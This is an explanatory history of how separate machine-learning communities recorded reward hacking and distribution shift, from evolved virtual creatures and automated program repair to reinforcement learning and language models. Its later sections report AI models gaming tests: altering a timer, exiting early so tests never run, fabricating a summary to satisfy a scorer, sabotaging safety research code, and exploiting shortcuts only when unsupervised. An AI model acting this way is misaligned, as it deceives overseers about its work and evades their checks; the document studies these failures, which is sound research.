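# How the Division of Machine Learning into Subfields Shaped Which Alignment Failures Were Noticed

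## Why machine learning has separate research communities, and how that could hide failures

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs whose behaviour comes from data or trial and error rather than from rules written by a programmer. Statisticians, data scientists and separate groups working on language, images, games and robots built the field, along with smaller groups in computer security and in evolutionary computation, which develops programs through random variation and selection. Each group is a research community whose members share conferences, journals, test problems, a vocabulary and a standard for good results.

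Each of these communities has at some point trained a system as planned and then seen it do something its designers did not intend. Researchers now call this an alignment failure, but many people who encountered one in earlier decades used another term or had none. The historical question is whether the divisions between communities delayed recognition of these failures, and if so, how.

### The basic terms

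Suppose the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner wants it to recognise dirt through a camera. Engineers collect ten thousand photographs of floors, label each one "dirty" or "clean", and let a program adjust itself until its answers match the labels. These photographs are the training data. The objective is the quantity the adjustments are meant to improve, here the share of photographs the program labels correctly. A program could do well by memorising the photographs, so the engineers hold back another thousand from training and check the program on those, which are called the test data.

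The machine also has to decide, from its sensor readings, whether to turn, go straight or return to its dock. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. Nobody can label every turn as right or wrong, so the engineers define a numerical reward, such as one point for each gram of dust picked up, and let the machine try things until it has a policy that earns many points. If several manufacturers then agree to test all their machines in the same furnished room, with a measured quantity of dust, and publish the scores, they have a benchmark.

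The maker wants a clean home. The grams of dust collected are a proxy for this, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. A vacuum cleaner that learned to spend its day by the front door, where dust blows in, might earn many points while the bedroom stayed filthy. An engineer who looked only at the points would think it was an excellent machine.

### What counts as a result

Different communities would ask different questions about that vacuum cleaner. A statistician would want to estimate how much dust it leaves behind, because a result in statistics is an estimate with its uncertainty, usually based on stated assumptions about how the data arose. A data scientist would want a better score, which could mean fewer returned machines for the manufacturer or a higher place on the leaderboard of an online prediction contest. In language processing (translation, answering questions, producing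 text) and computer vision (working out what an image shows), the ordinary publishable result is a better benchmark score than the last one. Reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, does much of its work in games and simulators, where a program can play millions of rounds cheaply, and its papers report how much reward a method earns and how quickly. Roboticists have to show that a machine works in a physical room, with carpet and chair legs.

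These are simplifications, and many people publish in more than one community. Still, the kind of result a community accepts determines which misbehaviour would spoil a paper. The vacuum cleaner by the front door would embarrass a roboticist demonstrating it in somebody's flat, but it would count as a success in a simulator study that reported only reward.

### Statistics and prediction

The best-known account of such a split comes from Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had earlier spent thirteen years as a consultant. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described nature as a black box that turns input variables *x* into responses *y*, and he divided statisticians into two cultures by how they study it. Those in the first assume a particular random process inside the box, estimate its parameters from the data, and check whether the model fits. Those in the second treat the inside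 as unknown and look for any function *f*(*x*) that predicts *y* well on held-out data. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second, though the statistician Brad Efron replied that the second was a good deal larger around Stanford. When Breiman described a new prediction method to a prominent colleague in the late 1970s, the colleague first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

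In the mid-1980s, neural networks and decision trees became available, and a new research community formed around them. According to Breiman, it consisted of young computer scientists, physicists and engineers "plus a few aging statisticians". They worked on speech, handwriting and image recognition, problems for which nobody could write a believable model of the data. They also started their own conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, now known as NeurIPS.

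Breiman was criticizing statisticians, and one of his examples is a study of faculty salaries at a university. Its author fitted a linear equation predicting salary from gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and readers took this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman complained that attention had gone to the model, when people should first have asked whether the data could answer the question and whether such a model was the right tool.

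The predictors' theory also had a weak point. Breiman reported that it made one assumption, that all the data are independent draws from the same unknown distribution, so that future cases resemble past ones. The eminent statistician David Cox objected in a published reply that prediction is often wanted "under quite different conditions from the data", and gave the future course of an epidemic as an example. Two of Breiman's consulting projects show why this assumption matters. To detect chlorine in chemical compounds, Breiman divided 30,000 compounds at random, 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, and reached 95% accuracy. To forecast ozone in Los Angeles, the ozone project used five years of weather records for training and the following two years for testing. A random division makes the test data resemble the training data by construction, so a change in the world can affect the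 score only with a division like the one by date.

Systems with equally good scores may also have learned different things. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. A community that ranks systems by test error alone has no reason to prefer one of the 32 to another, even if they would behave very differently in other settings.

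### How scores came to define progress

In a 2017 look back at fifty years of data science, the statistician David Donoho thought Breiman had missed the practice that made the prediction culture so productive. Following the linguist Mark Liberman, Donoho called it the common task framework. It has three ingredients: a public set of training data, a group of competitors who all try to learn the same prediction rule from it, and a referee who runs each entry on hidden test data and reports the score automatically.

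The practice grew out of the near-collapse of American research on machine translation. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed the field, judged it prone to "glamor and deceit", and all but ended its funding for decades. Work revived when a group at IBM obtained Canadian government documents in matching English and French and began to make measurable progress. By the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, had adopted shared tasks for translation research, and the national standards institute kept the hidden data. DARPA later used the method for fingerprints, speaker identification and much else, and Netflix paid a million dollars to the winners of a contest to predict its customers' film choices. Liberman summarized the experience by saying that error rates fall by a steady percentage each year and that even a one per cent gain can be cause for celebration.

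This solved a real problem, because persuasive presentation does little to raise a score on a hidden test set. Donoho claimed that machine learning has succeeded essentially where people have applied the framework systematically, and that a winning entry is "essentially ready for immediate deployment". The second claim holds only if the place of deployment resembles the hidden test data, which is the condition Cox had questioned. The framework also has a social drawback. *Post-Workshop Report on Science meets Engineering in Deep Learning NeurIPS 2019, Vancouver* (2020), by the workshop's organisers Sagun, Gulcehre and colleagues, describes a publication contest in which "breaking records on a given task is the sole goal". In such a contest, a failure that doesn't lower the score doesn't become anyone's research problem.

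The framework itself was slow to spread from engineering to statistics. Donoho could not recall a major statistics conference that had featured it in a main presentation, although engineers had been using it openly for about thirty years.

### Two accounts of how boundaries hide knowledge

In 1969, the social psychologist Donald Campbell offered an explanation for why published knowledge can fail to spread between disciplines. As Jacobs (2021) retells it in *The Critique of Disciplinary Silos*, each discipline ranks its topics, and scholars who want a career work on those near the top. Everyone therefore drifts towards the centre of their own field and neglects the topics at its margins. CASTAC's *Academography and Disciplinary Ethnocentrism* (2017), a blog post on academic tribalism, quotes Campbell's description of the result as "a redundant piling up of highly similar specialties leaving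 interdisciplinary gaps". His ideal was narrow specialties that overlap like fish scales, so that together they cover the whole surface. Hodgson (2022), in *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge*, reads Campbell as preferring focused specialties that cross disciplinary lines to interdisciplinarity without limits.

Jacobs doubts, with some reason, that disciplines leave the gaps Campbell described. Campbell gave no evidence that disciplines had failed and never listed the topics they had supposedly missed. Ambitious researchers also have a motive to take up neglected topics, and funding can draw them there. Jacobs points to education, which psychologists, sociologists, economists, anthropologists and political scientists all study, and concludes that overlap is more common than gaps. Education is only one example, and a well-funded one, but the distinction between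 gaps and overlap is useful. If Campbell's gaps are real, some failures should have gone unrecorded because they were marginal to every community. Several communities should have recorded the same failure without reading each other if overlap is the rule. Campbell allowed that the problem might be neighbouring disciplines ignoring one another's contributions.

Don Swanson, an information scientist at Chicago, studied cases where the knowledge exists but nobody has put it together, which he called undiscovered public knowledge. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996), a later survey, describes the structure of these cases. One body of literature shows that A affects B, another shows that B affects C, and someone who read both would suspect that A affects C. There may be no such reader if articles in the two literatures never cite each other and no third article cites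 them together. The problem grows with specialisation because the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of specialties. Ten specialties form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

Swanson's first example, from 1986, linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold. Nutrition research had shown that fish oil can make blood less viscous, and separate medical research had reported abnormally viscous blood in Raynaud's patients. Swanson found no published suggestion that fish oil might help these patients, so he proposed it. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College then tested the idea in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil, without patients or doctors knowing which, and timed how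 long each patient could bear cold before an attack. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Only patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another illness benefited.

Swanson wrote to an information science journal that the trial supported the main point, that literatures which ignore each other are a source of new knowledge. The trial does support the medical guess, on a small sample, but it is harder to say whether the guess had been unknown. The Albany doctors based their trial on the effect of these fatty acids on blood vessels starved of oxygen, and may have arrived at the idea by themselves. Swanson and Smalheiser claimed only to describe the printed record and left open what anyone privately knew. Two of their seven examples also complicate the point about literatures that ignore each other. The literatures on Alzheimer's disease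 and the drug indomethacin did cite each other, as did those on Alzheimer's and oestrogen, yet useful links between them had still gone unremarked.

### The complaint from inside machine learning

Machine learning researchers have described a similar problem in their own field. At the 2019 NeurIPS workshop, a panel moderated by Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University discussed how the rapid growth of computer science had produced many sub-communities, each with its own vocabulary and methods. In their account of the session, Sagun and colleagues blame this separation for "old results often being independently rediscovered" and for making it hard to find competent reviewers for papers that span two areas. They add that the pressure to publish makes both problems worse.

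The organisers are well placed to know, so their testimony makes the thesis worth testing. But it is not a measurement, and citation and co-authorship figures are the place to look for one. The organisers also name no rediscovered result in that passage. They describe something closer to Jacobs's overlap than to Campbell's empty space.

### Four steps of noticing

"Noticing" a failure covers four events that can happen decades apart. Someone encounters the failure in practice, as when an engineer sees the vacuum cleaner parked by the front door. Someone describes it in print. Someone identifies it as a general problem, where others had seen a quirk of one machine. Someone tells the research communities that had not found it themselves.

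Encountering a failure leaves little evidence, because engineers fix odd behaviour and move on. The earliest publication therefore shows only that people had encountered the failure by then. Whether a failure is recorded depends on what journals and conferences will accept. The 2019 workshop invited negative results specifically because they are hard to get accepted elsewhere.

Confusing names can make researchers miss relevant work even when everyone is publishing. In statistics, "covariate shift" means that the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) found that an influential paper on training neural networks had used the term for any change in a model's inputs, and that a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift" at the time returned that paper first. A newcomer searching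 for the older idea would have found a different one. Searches can also miss relevant work when two names are used for the same failure. The main evidence that findings carried over between subfields is citations, along with people who publish in both.

Suppose roboticists clearly described a failure in 1990 and language researchers announced it as new in 2002. The delay supports the thesis if the language researchers cited nothing from robotics, both groups described the same mechanism and not just a similar symptom, and language systems that could fail this way were already in use during those twelve years. It is much weaker evidence if most roboticists also ignored the finding. If language researchers cited the 1990 paper early but carried on as before, they knew about the failure, and something else, perhaps money or habit, delayed their response. And if their systems could not fail this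 way until 2001, they took only about a year to report it.

A missing citation is weak evidence by itself that one group didn't know about another's work, since people sometimes forget to cite work they know or leave it out on purpose. Several missing citations, together with a different vocabulary and a repeat of the earlier group's mistakes, are much stronger evidence. Failures that fell into one of Campbell's gaps are the hardest to establish, because no community would have written them down at the time. Historians can find these failures only after someone has described them, so they can learn from the record how late some were noticed, but not how many are still unnoticed.

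## Reward hacking in simulated evolution, software repair and reinforcement learning

Reward hacking is scoring highly on a stated objective without achieving what the designers wanted that objective to measure. The vacuum cleaner that spends its day by the front door is an example. Researchers also call it specification gaming when they want to stress that the fault lies in the task description. Researchers in evolutionary computation, software repair and reinforcement learning had all published examples by 2010, more than a decade before language models began to cheat on programming tests.

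### Simulated evolution

In evolutionary computation, a program starts with a population of random designs and scores each one with a formula called the fitness function. It then discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The researcher doesn't specify how to solve the problem and guides the search only through the fitness function, which is therefore a proxy for what the researcher wants.

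Karl Sims used this method in 1994 to evolve virtual animals out of connected blocks, with a simple neural network turning the joints. He wanted animals that could walk, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), the animals instead evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. When a stiff pole ten metres high topples, its midpoint lands about five metres away, which averages half a metre per second over ten seconds. Some of the creatures also somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims then gave each creature time to collapse before he started measuring, so height alone no longer raised its score.

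Peter Krcah of Charles University in Prague, who built on Sims's work, had similar trouble with creatures that were supposed to jump. Krcah first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced animals about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still, because a tower's centre of gravity is already high. Krcah therefore switched to measuring how far from the ground the creature's lowest block got. Some very tall creatures then scored nearly ten times as well as before. When Krcah watched them, they were falling over rather than jumping, which could not be seen from the scores alone. Each consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first, and swung the foot up through the air as it fell.

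The same thing happened in more practical work. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that beat two earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer's group tried to infer the layers of rock under a site from the echoes of controlled explosions. The evolved layouts scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert who looked at them saw chaotic piles of rock that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept. Lehman and colleagues explain that experts leave some constraints unstated because no human colleague would violate them, so a lens designer doesn't think to forbid a 20-metre lens.

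### Why the stories stayed oral

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for stories to mailing lists on digital evolution. The 32 anecdotes they chose from 90 submissions represent the work of more than 50 researchers, and they made the contributors co-authors. Some of the stories concern reward hacking in the narrow sense. Others involve exploits of faulty simulated physics, and many are pleasant surprises, such as an evolved table that somebody built and used for nearly twenty years.

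Most of these stories had circulated by word of mouth, often as comic relief in conference talks. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons why they went unpublished. Surprise is a personal experience, which fits poorly with the impersonal style of scientific papers. The odd behaviour was usually irrelevant to the research question or got in its way, so the researchers fixed the fitness function and carried on. Authors are also expected to report their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others, and reviewers often punish those who don't. All three reasons concern what journals will print, and none depends on a boundary between fields, since the researchers who left these stories unpublished were telling them to each other.

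A collection of favourites cannot show how common the failure was. Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is probably the most frequent surprise in their field, but they leave a survey of practitioners to future work. They also exaggerate when they write that the phenomenon is "nowhere to be found in the academic literature", since they cite a 1999 conference paper by Schoenauer and three co-authors whose title, *Evolutionary algorithms as fitness function debuggers*, nearly describes the general problem. In terms of the four steps of noticing, people in evolutionary computation had encountered reward hacking by 1994 and recorded it by 1999. Krcah's difficulties suggest that knowing about one loophole does little to help a researcher avoid the next.

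Joel Lehman, the collection's first author, returned to the subject a year later in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), an essay written at Uber's AI laboratory. He described reward hacking as familiar to nearly everyone in the field. Negative side effects are a related but unfamiliar failure, in which a system reaches its goal but causes damage on the way, like a robot that crosses a room correctly and knocks over a vase. Evolutionary robotics had few such accidents because its simulated worlds contained little to damage. A typical one contains walls, a wheeled robot and whatever objects the task requires, such as a light switch or tokens to collect. A richer world would take longer to build and compute, and would distract from the research question. Researchers who moved a robot from simulation into a real room usually arranged the room to resemble the simulation, and watched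 the robot closely during a single trial.

This is one insider's judgement, but it describes clearly how a community's test problems can hide a failure. Researchers can't see a robot break things in a simulated world where nothing is breakable. The bare worlds also help to explain why the field found reward hacking funny. Lehman points out that researchers could revise a fitness function as often as they liked, and a bad one wasted only time and computation.

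### Software repair

Automated program repair is a branch of software engineering that tries to fix bugs without a programmer. One of its first tools, GenProg, came directly out of evolutionary computation. Stephanie Forrest, Westley Weimer and two colleagues described it in 2009 at the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference.

The user supplies a faulty program and a test suite, a collection of inputs with checks on the program's answers. Martinez and Monperrus (2018) explain in *Astor* that tools of this kind first run the tests to find which lines of the program are active when a test fails. The software then alters those suspicious lines, for example by inserting a statement copied from elsewhere in the same program, and runs the tests again on each altered version. It is more likely to build new versions from those that fail fewer tests, and it counts a version that fails none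 as repaired. Martinez and Monperrus state that the test suite is a proxy for the program's specification.

At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, researchers tried GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In another experiment, programs were scored on how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although inspection showed that they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and the carelessly written comparison gave every program full marks when the files were missing. When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever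 and so used none.

Weimer and colleagues reported the deleted files in a 2010 paper at a software engineering conference, and Weimer reported the empty list in a 2013 paper. Researchers in software repair had a stronger motive to publish such cases than Sims or Krcah had, because a tool that makes wrong repairs fails at its only purpose.

By 2015, software repair researchers were measuring the problem and calling it overfitting. Smith and colleagues used the term for a patch that passes every test available to the repair tool but fails on other inputs. Statisticians had long used it for a model that fits its training data but does badly on new data. Also in 2015, Qi and colleagues checked the patches that three repair tools had produced and found that most of the accepted ones simply removed functionality from the program. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez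 and Monperrus, 2019) reports overfitting rates of 92% to 98% from that study, depending on the tool. A later study of two collections of C programs found rates of 73% to 81%.

Those figures depend on deciding which patches are correct, which turned out to be difficult. Usually people compared a patch by eye with a human programmer's correction, and those people were often the tool's developers. Ye and colleagues describe one patch that three different tools had produced for the same bug. One team had judged it correct, another had judged it overfitting, and the third couldn't tell. Outside experts then called it overfitting. After exchanging emails with Ye and colleagues, two of the original teams agreed that it was correct.

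Ye and colleagues proposed replacing much of this reading with more tests. They ran the same random inputs on a human-corrected version of the program and on the automatically patched version, and counted any difference in behaviour against the patch. They applied almost 4.5 million such tests to 638 patches from 14 tools. The tests caught 274 of the 381 patches that people had labelled overfitting, and wrongly rejected 6 of the 257 labelled correct. They also exposed ten patches that the tools' developers had wrongly called correct. The approach needs a correct program for comparison, which is available in a research benchmark but not when a tool is used on a new bug.

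Patch overfitting and reward hacking overlap but are not identical. A program that deletes the answers is clearly hacking its score, but a patch that works for the tested inputs and fails for an untested one looks more like an ordinary failure to generalise. The rates above include both. Both occur because the tool selects programs by a score that an incorrect program can max out. A search for "reward hacking" would have found none of this work.

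### Reinforcement learning

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, used reinforcement learning to train a simulated bicycle rider to stay upright and reach a distant goal. A learner rewarded only on arrival may never get there by chance, so they added a small reward for moving towards the goal, but no penalty for moving away from it. The rider learned to cycle in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward during the half of each lap that took it towards the goal.

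Rewards that guide a learner towards a goal are known as shaping, and the community responded to this problem within a year. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked which extra rewards can do no harm. Their answer starts by giving every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is then

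γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is a number up to 1 by which the learner discounts later rewards. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ equal to 1, riding ten metres closer earns ten points and riding ten metres away loses ten, so a full circle earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best.

Reinforcement learning researchers had therefore documented the failure and found a remedy for one version of it by 1999. The theorem shows how to add to a reward without distorting it, but this doesn't help if the original reward is itself a poor proxy, as it was in the field's most famous example. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and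 the researchers used those points as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

The boat became well known because there was a video of it and because some researchers were by then worried about where such behaviour could lead. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind began to publish a list of similar cases from across the field, including the boat, the bicycle, Sims's falling creatures and GenProg's empty list. It was the first widely read collection to group examples from evolution, software repair and reinforcement learning under one name, specification gaming. In the same year, Lehman and colleagues noted that AI safety researchers called such outcomes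 reward hacking, and offered their own anecdotes from simulated evolution as further evidence.

### Goodhart's law and a formal definition

Social scientists had described the human version decades earlier. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Donald Campbell, the psychologist who wanted specialties to overlap like fish scales, argued in the same decade that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more open it becomes to corruption. Most people now quote Goodhart's law as the rule that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure. For example, some American universities tried to look more selective by rejecting their best-qualified applicants, who would probably have gone elsewhere.

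Both laws are observations about institutions, and neither says when a proxy is safe to optimize. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal answer. Let *J*₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under one reward function, and *J*₂(π) its total under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

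*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Changing from π to π′ raises the score on the proxy and lowers the score on the true objective. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are unhackable, so a policy that scores higher than another on the proxy never scores lower on the true objective.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point to the owner, and there are three policies and two possible proxies to consider.

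| Policy | True value | Proxy that counts only the attic | Proxy that counts the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner prefers the reverse. The second is unhackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms, because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, although it gives the first two policies the same score.

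The second proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Suppose it cleans the bedroom and kitchen on 90% of days and does nothing on the other 10%. This policy has a true value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a proxy score of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Cleaning only the attic has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 1, so the proxy ranks it above the random policy even though its true value is lower. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that, if a robot can use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in exactly the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value and so provides no guidance.

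The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum,

*J*(π) = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) *F*^π(*s*, *a*),

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *F*^π(*s*, *a*) is how often the policy does so, with later visits counting for less. When policies can vary continuously, so can these frequencies. Unless the two reward functions agree on every comparison, some small change in the frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. It doesn't help to consider only policies that already score close to the maximum. The conclusion does change if the set of policies is finite, as when the robot must make a fixed choice in every state. Useful unhackable proxies then always exist, although finding one may be hard. Some infinite sets of policies allow them too, but others do not.

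Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, since training may never reach the policies that cause trouble. Their definition also counts harmless cases, in which a policy scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true objective. They consider such cases unlikely and give the example of a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan object in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that a definition under which practically every proxy fails is too restrictive. They add that it omits the requirement that the proxy be plausible in the first place. If a designer rewarded the exact opposite of the true objective, the outcome would be terrible, but few people would call it reward hacking. They therefore require that the proxy correlate with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, and define hacking as optimizing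 the proxy with worse results than that behaviour gives.

Experiments suggest that flawed rewards can lead to reward hacking but don't always. In a 2022 study, Pan and colleagues designed flawed rewards for nine settings in several simulated environments, and training led to reward hacking in five. Sometimes the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising.

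Skalse and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, this study is the first peer-reviewed work to focus specifically on reward hacking. That may be true of the phrase and of reinforcement learning, but software repair researchers had been measuring a closely related failure since 2015, in peer-reviewed papers and on real programs. Skalse and colleagues did look beyond their own field for examples, mentioning Goodhart, the universities, and a circuit from a 2002 evolutionary computation paper that was supposed to generate its own signal but instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers.

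### Language models

In the mid-2020s, developers began to train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, often rewarding them for passing automatic tests. This gave the models the same kind of objective as GenProg, and reports of cheating soon followed. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR suggested that the difference might arise because o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster and altered the timer.

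Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether this kind of training causes the behaviour. They built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has to complete several tasks and save the answers, but the file describing one task is empty. A scoring program checks only that every answer exists and has the right format. In a recorded attempt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and then invented a summary of an article it had never seen. Another situation is a programming problem with one wrong test, so only an incorrect program can pass all the tests.

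Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every leading model they tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the eight situations. Grok 4 cheated most often and the two Claude models least often. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the researchers compared four openly available models before and after it. All four cheated more afterward, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average increase was about 300% in programming tasks and 43% elsewhere. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier versions couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to be able to cheat. Telling a model not to use a particular trick reduced cheating considerably but did not end it, and outside an experiment nobody has a complete list of tricks to forbid. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so the ranking is out of date, but the comparison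 before and after training is likely to stay relevant for longer.

Researchers at Anthropic reported a more worrying result in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where they knew cheating was possible. One trick was to end the program early with the code that signals success, so that the tests never ran. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging the code of a safety research project. This wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, even though the model went on cheating. The documents made the experiment somewhat artificial, but nothing in the older literature corresponds to this finding.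 Sims's creatures had each evolved for a single task, so their habit of falling over had no other behaviour to affect.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) revisited an old example, a boat race in which the agent earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. The race is one of a set of small grid worlds that DeepMind researchers designed in 2017 to test safety problems, and Çağatan and Zhao converted the set into text for language models to read. Each world has a visible reward and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted, which in the boat race is completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao trained models of several sizes on the visible reward, and the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The larger ones reached about 22 points of visible reward and almost none of the hidden reward, which has a maximum of about 50.

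This was probably not hacking in the full sense. A different model, which had received no training on the game, completed laps and earned 24 points of visible reward and 48 of hidden reward, so going back and forth earned no more than racing properly. Çağatan and Zhao themselves blame a failure to explore. Their models found something that earned reward immediately and never tried anything else. Their clearest case of hacking is in a world with a shortcut that loses the agent points only when a supervisor is present. Before training, the models did poorly on both measures. Afterwards, the largest model earned about 40 points of visible reward and 25 of hidden reward, because it took the shortcut whenever it could.

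In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that reward hacking has long been recognised as "a theoretical curiosity in classical reinforcement learning". None of the survey's 227 references comes from evolutionary computation or concerns patch overfitting, although Wang and colleagues discuss models that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass. GenProg's file deletions, a practical nuisance in 2010, are a close precedent for that behaviour. The reference lists of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues and of Çağatan and Zhao also contain nothing from evolutionary computation or software repair.

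All three papers do cite a 2020 article about specification gaming by Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, which accompanies Krakovna's list. A reader can therefore reach the falling creatures and the empty list in two steps. The stories thus reached another field mostly without the literature around them. Krakovna's list includes the anecdotes about GenProg but not the years of work on how to tell a correct patch from one that merely passes its tests.

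These missing citations probably did not delay the discovery of reward hacking in language models, since reports of models cheating multiplied from late 2024, soon after the relevant kind of training became common. If anything was lost, it was more likely knowledge of methods. A team that trains a model on test results needs to know how often a passing program is wrong, how far to trust its own judgement of that, and how many additional tests would catch most of the errors. Ye and colleagues had published figures on each of these questions in 2019. However, groups within the same field also duplicate each other's work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that another group studying language models had built a very similar programming test with impossible tasks at the same time, and that neither group had known of the other's work.

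## Distribution shift in statistics, data mining, language processing and computer vision

A system with a sound objective can still fail because the cases it is used on differ from its training data, a difference researchers now usually call distribution shift. David Cox described the problem in his 2001 reply to Breiman, where he discussed prediction under conditions unlike those of the data. By then economists had been correcting one form of it for more than twenty years, and researchers who study data streams had a name for another. Language processing and computer vision researchers added their own names over the next ten years.

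### Three ways a distribution can change

Let *x* be what a system observes about a case and *y* the right answer. The joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) describes how often each combination of observation and answer occurs. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between this distribution in training and in use. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways,

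*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*y* | *x*) *P*(*x*) = *P*(*x* | *y*) *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of an answer given the observation. A change in one factor while its partner stays the same produces one of three types of shift.

In covariate shift, *P*(*x*) changes but *P*(*y* | *x*) does not. Amos Storkey gives an example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model uses people's smoking habits to predict whether they will have lung cancer in five years. A ban on smoking in public changes how much people smoke, but the risk for a person with given habits stays the same.

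In prior probability shift, *P*(*y*) changes and *P*(*x* | *y*) does not. Suppose half the messages in a spam filter's training data were spam, but 80% are spam in use, while spam and ordinary messages each look the same as before. Jiang (2008), in *A Literature Survey on Domain Adaptation of Statistical Classifiers*, corrects for this by multiplying the filter's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's new share to its old share, then rescaling the results to add up to one. The ratios here are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for spam and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for ordinary mail. If the filter gives a message a 30% chance of being spam, the correction raises this to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28), or about 63%, so the filter would block a message it would otherwise have delivered.

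In concept shift, the relation between *x* and *y* changes. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) mention tax law as an example in *Characterizing Concept Drift*. After a reform, a taxpayer whose affairs have not changed may no longer be complying with the law. Adjusting for the mix of taxpayers cannot fix a model that learned the old rules.

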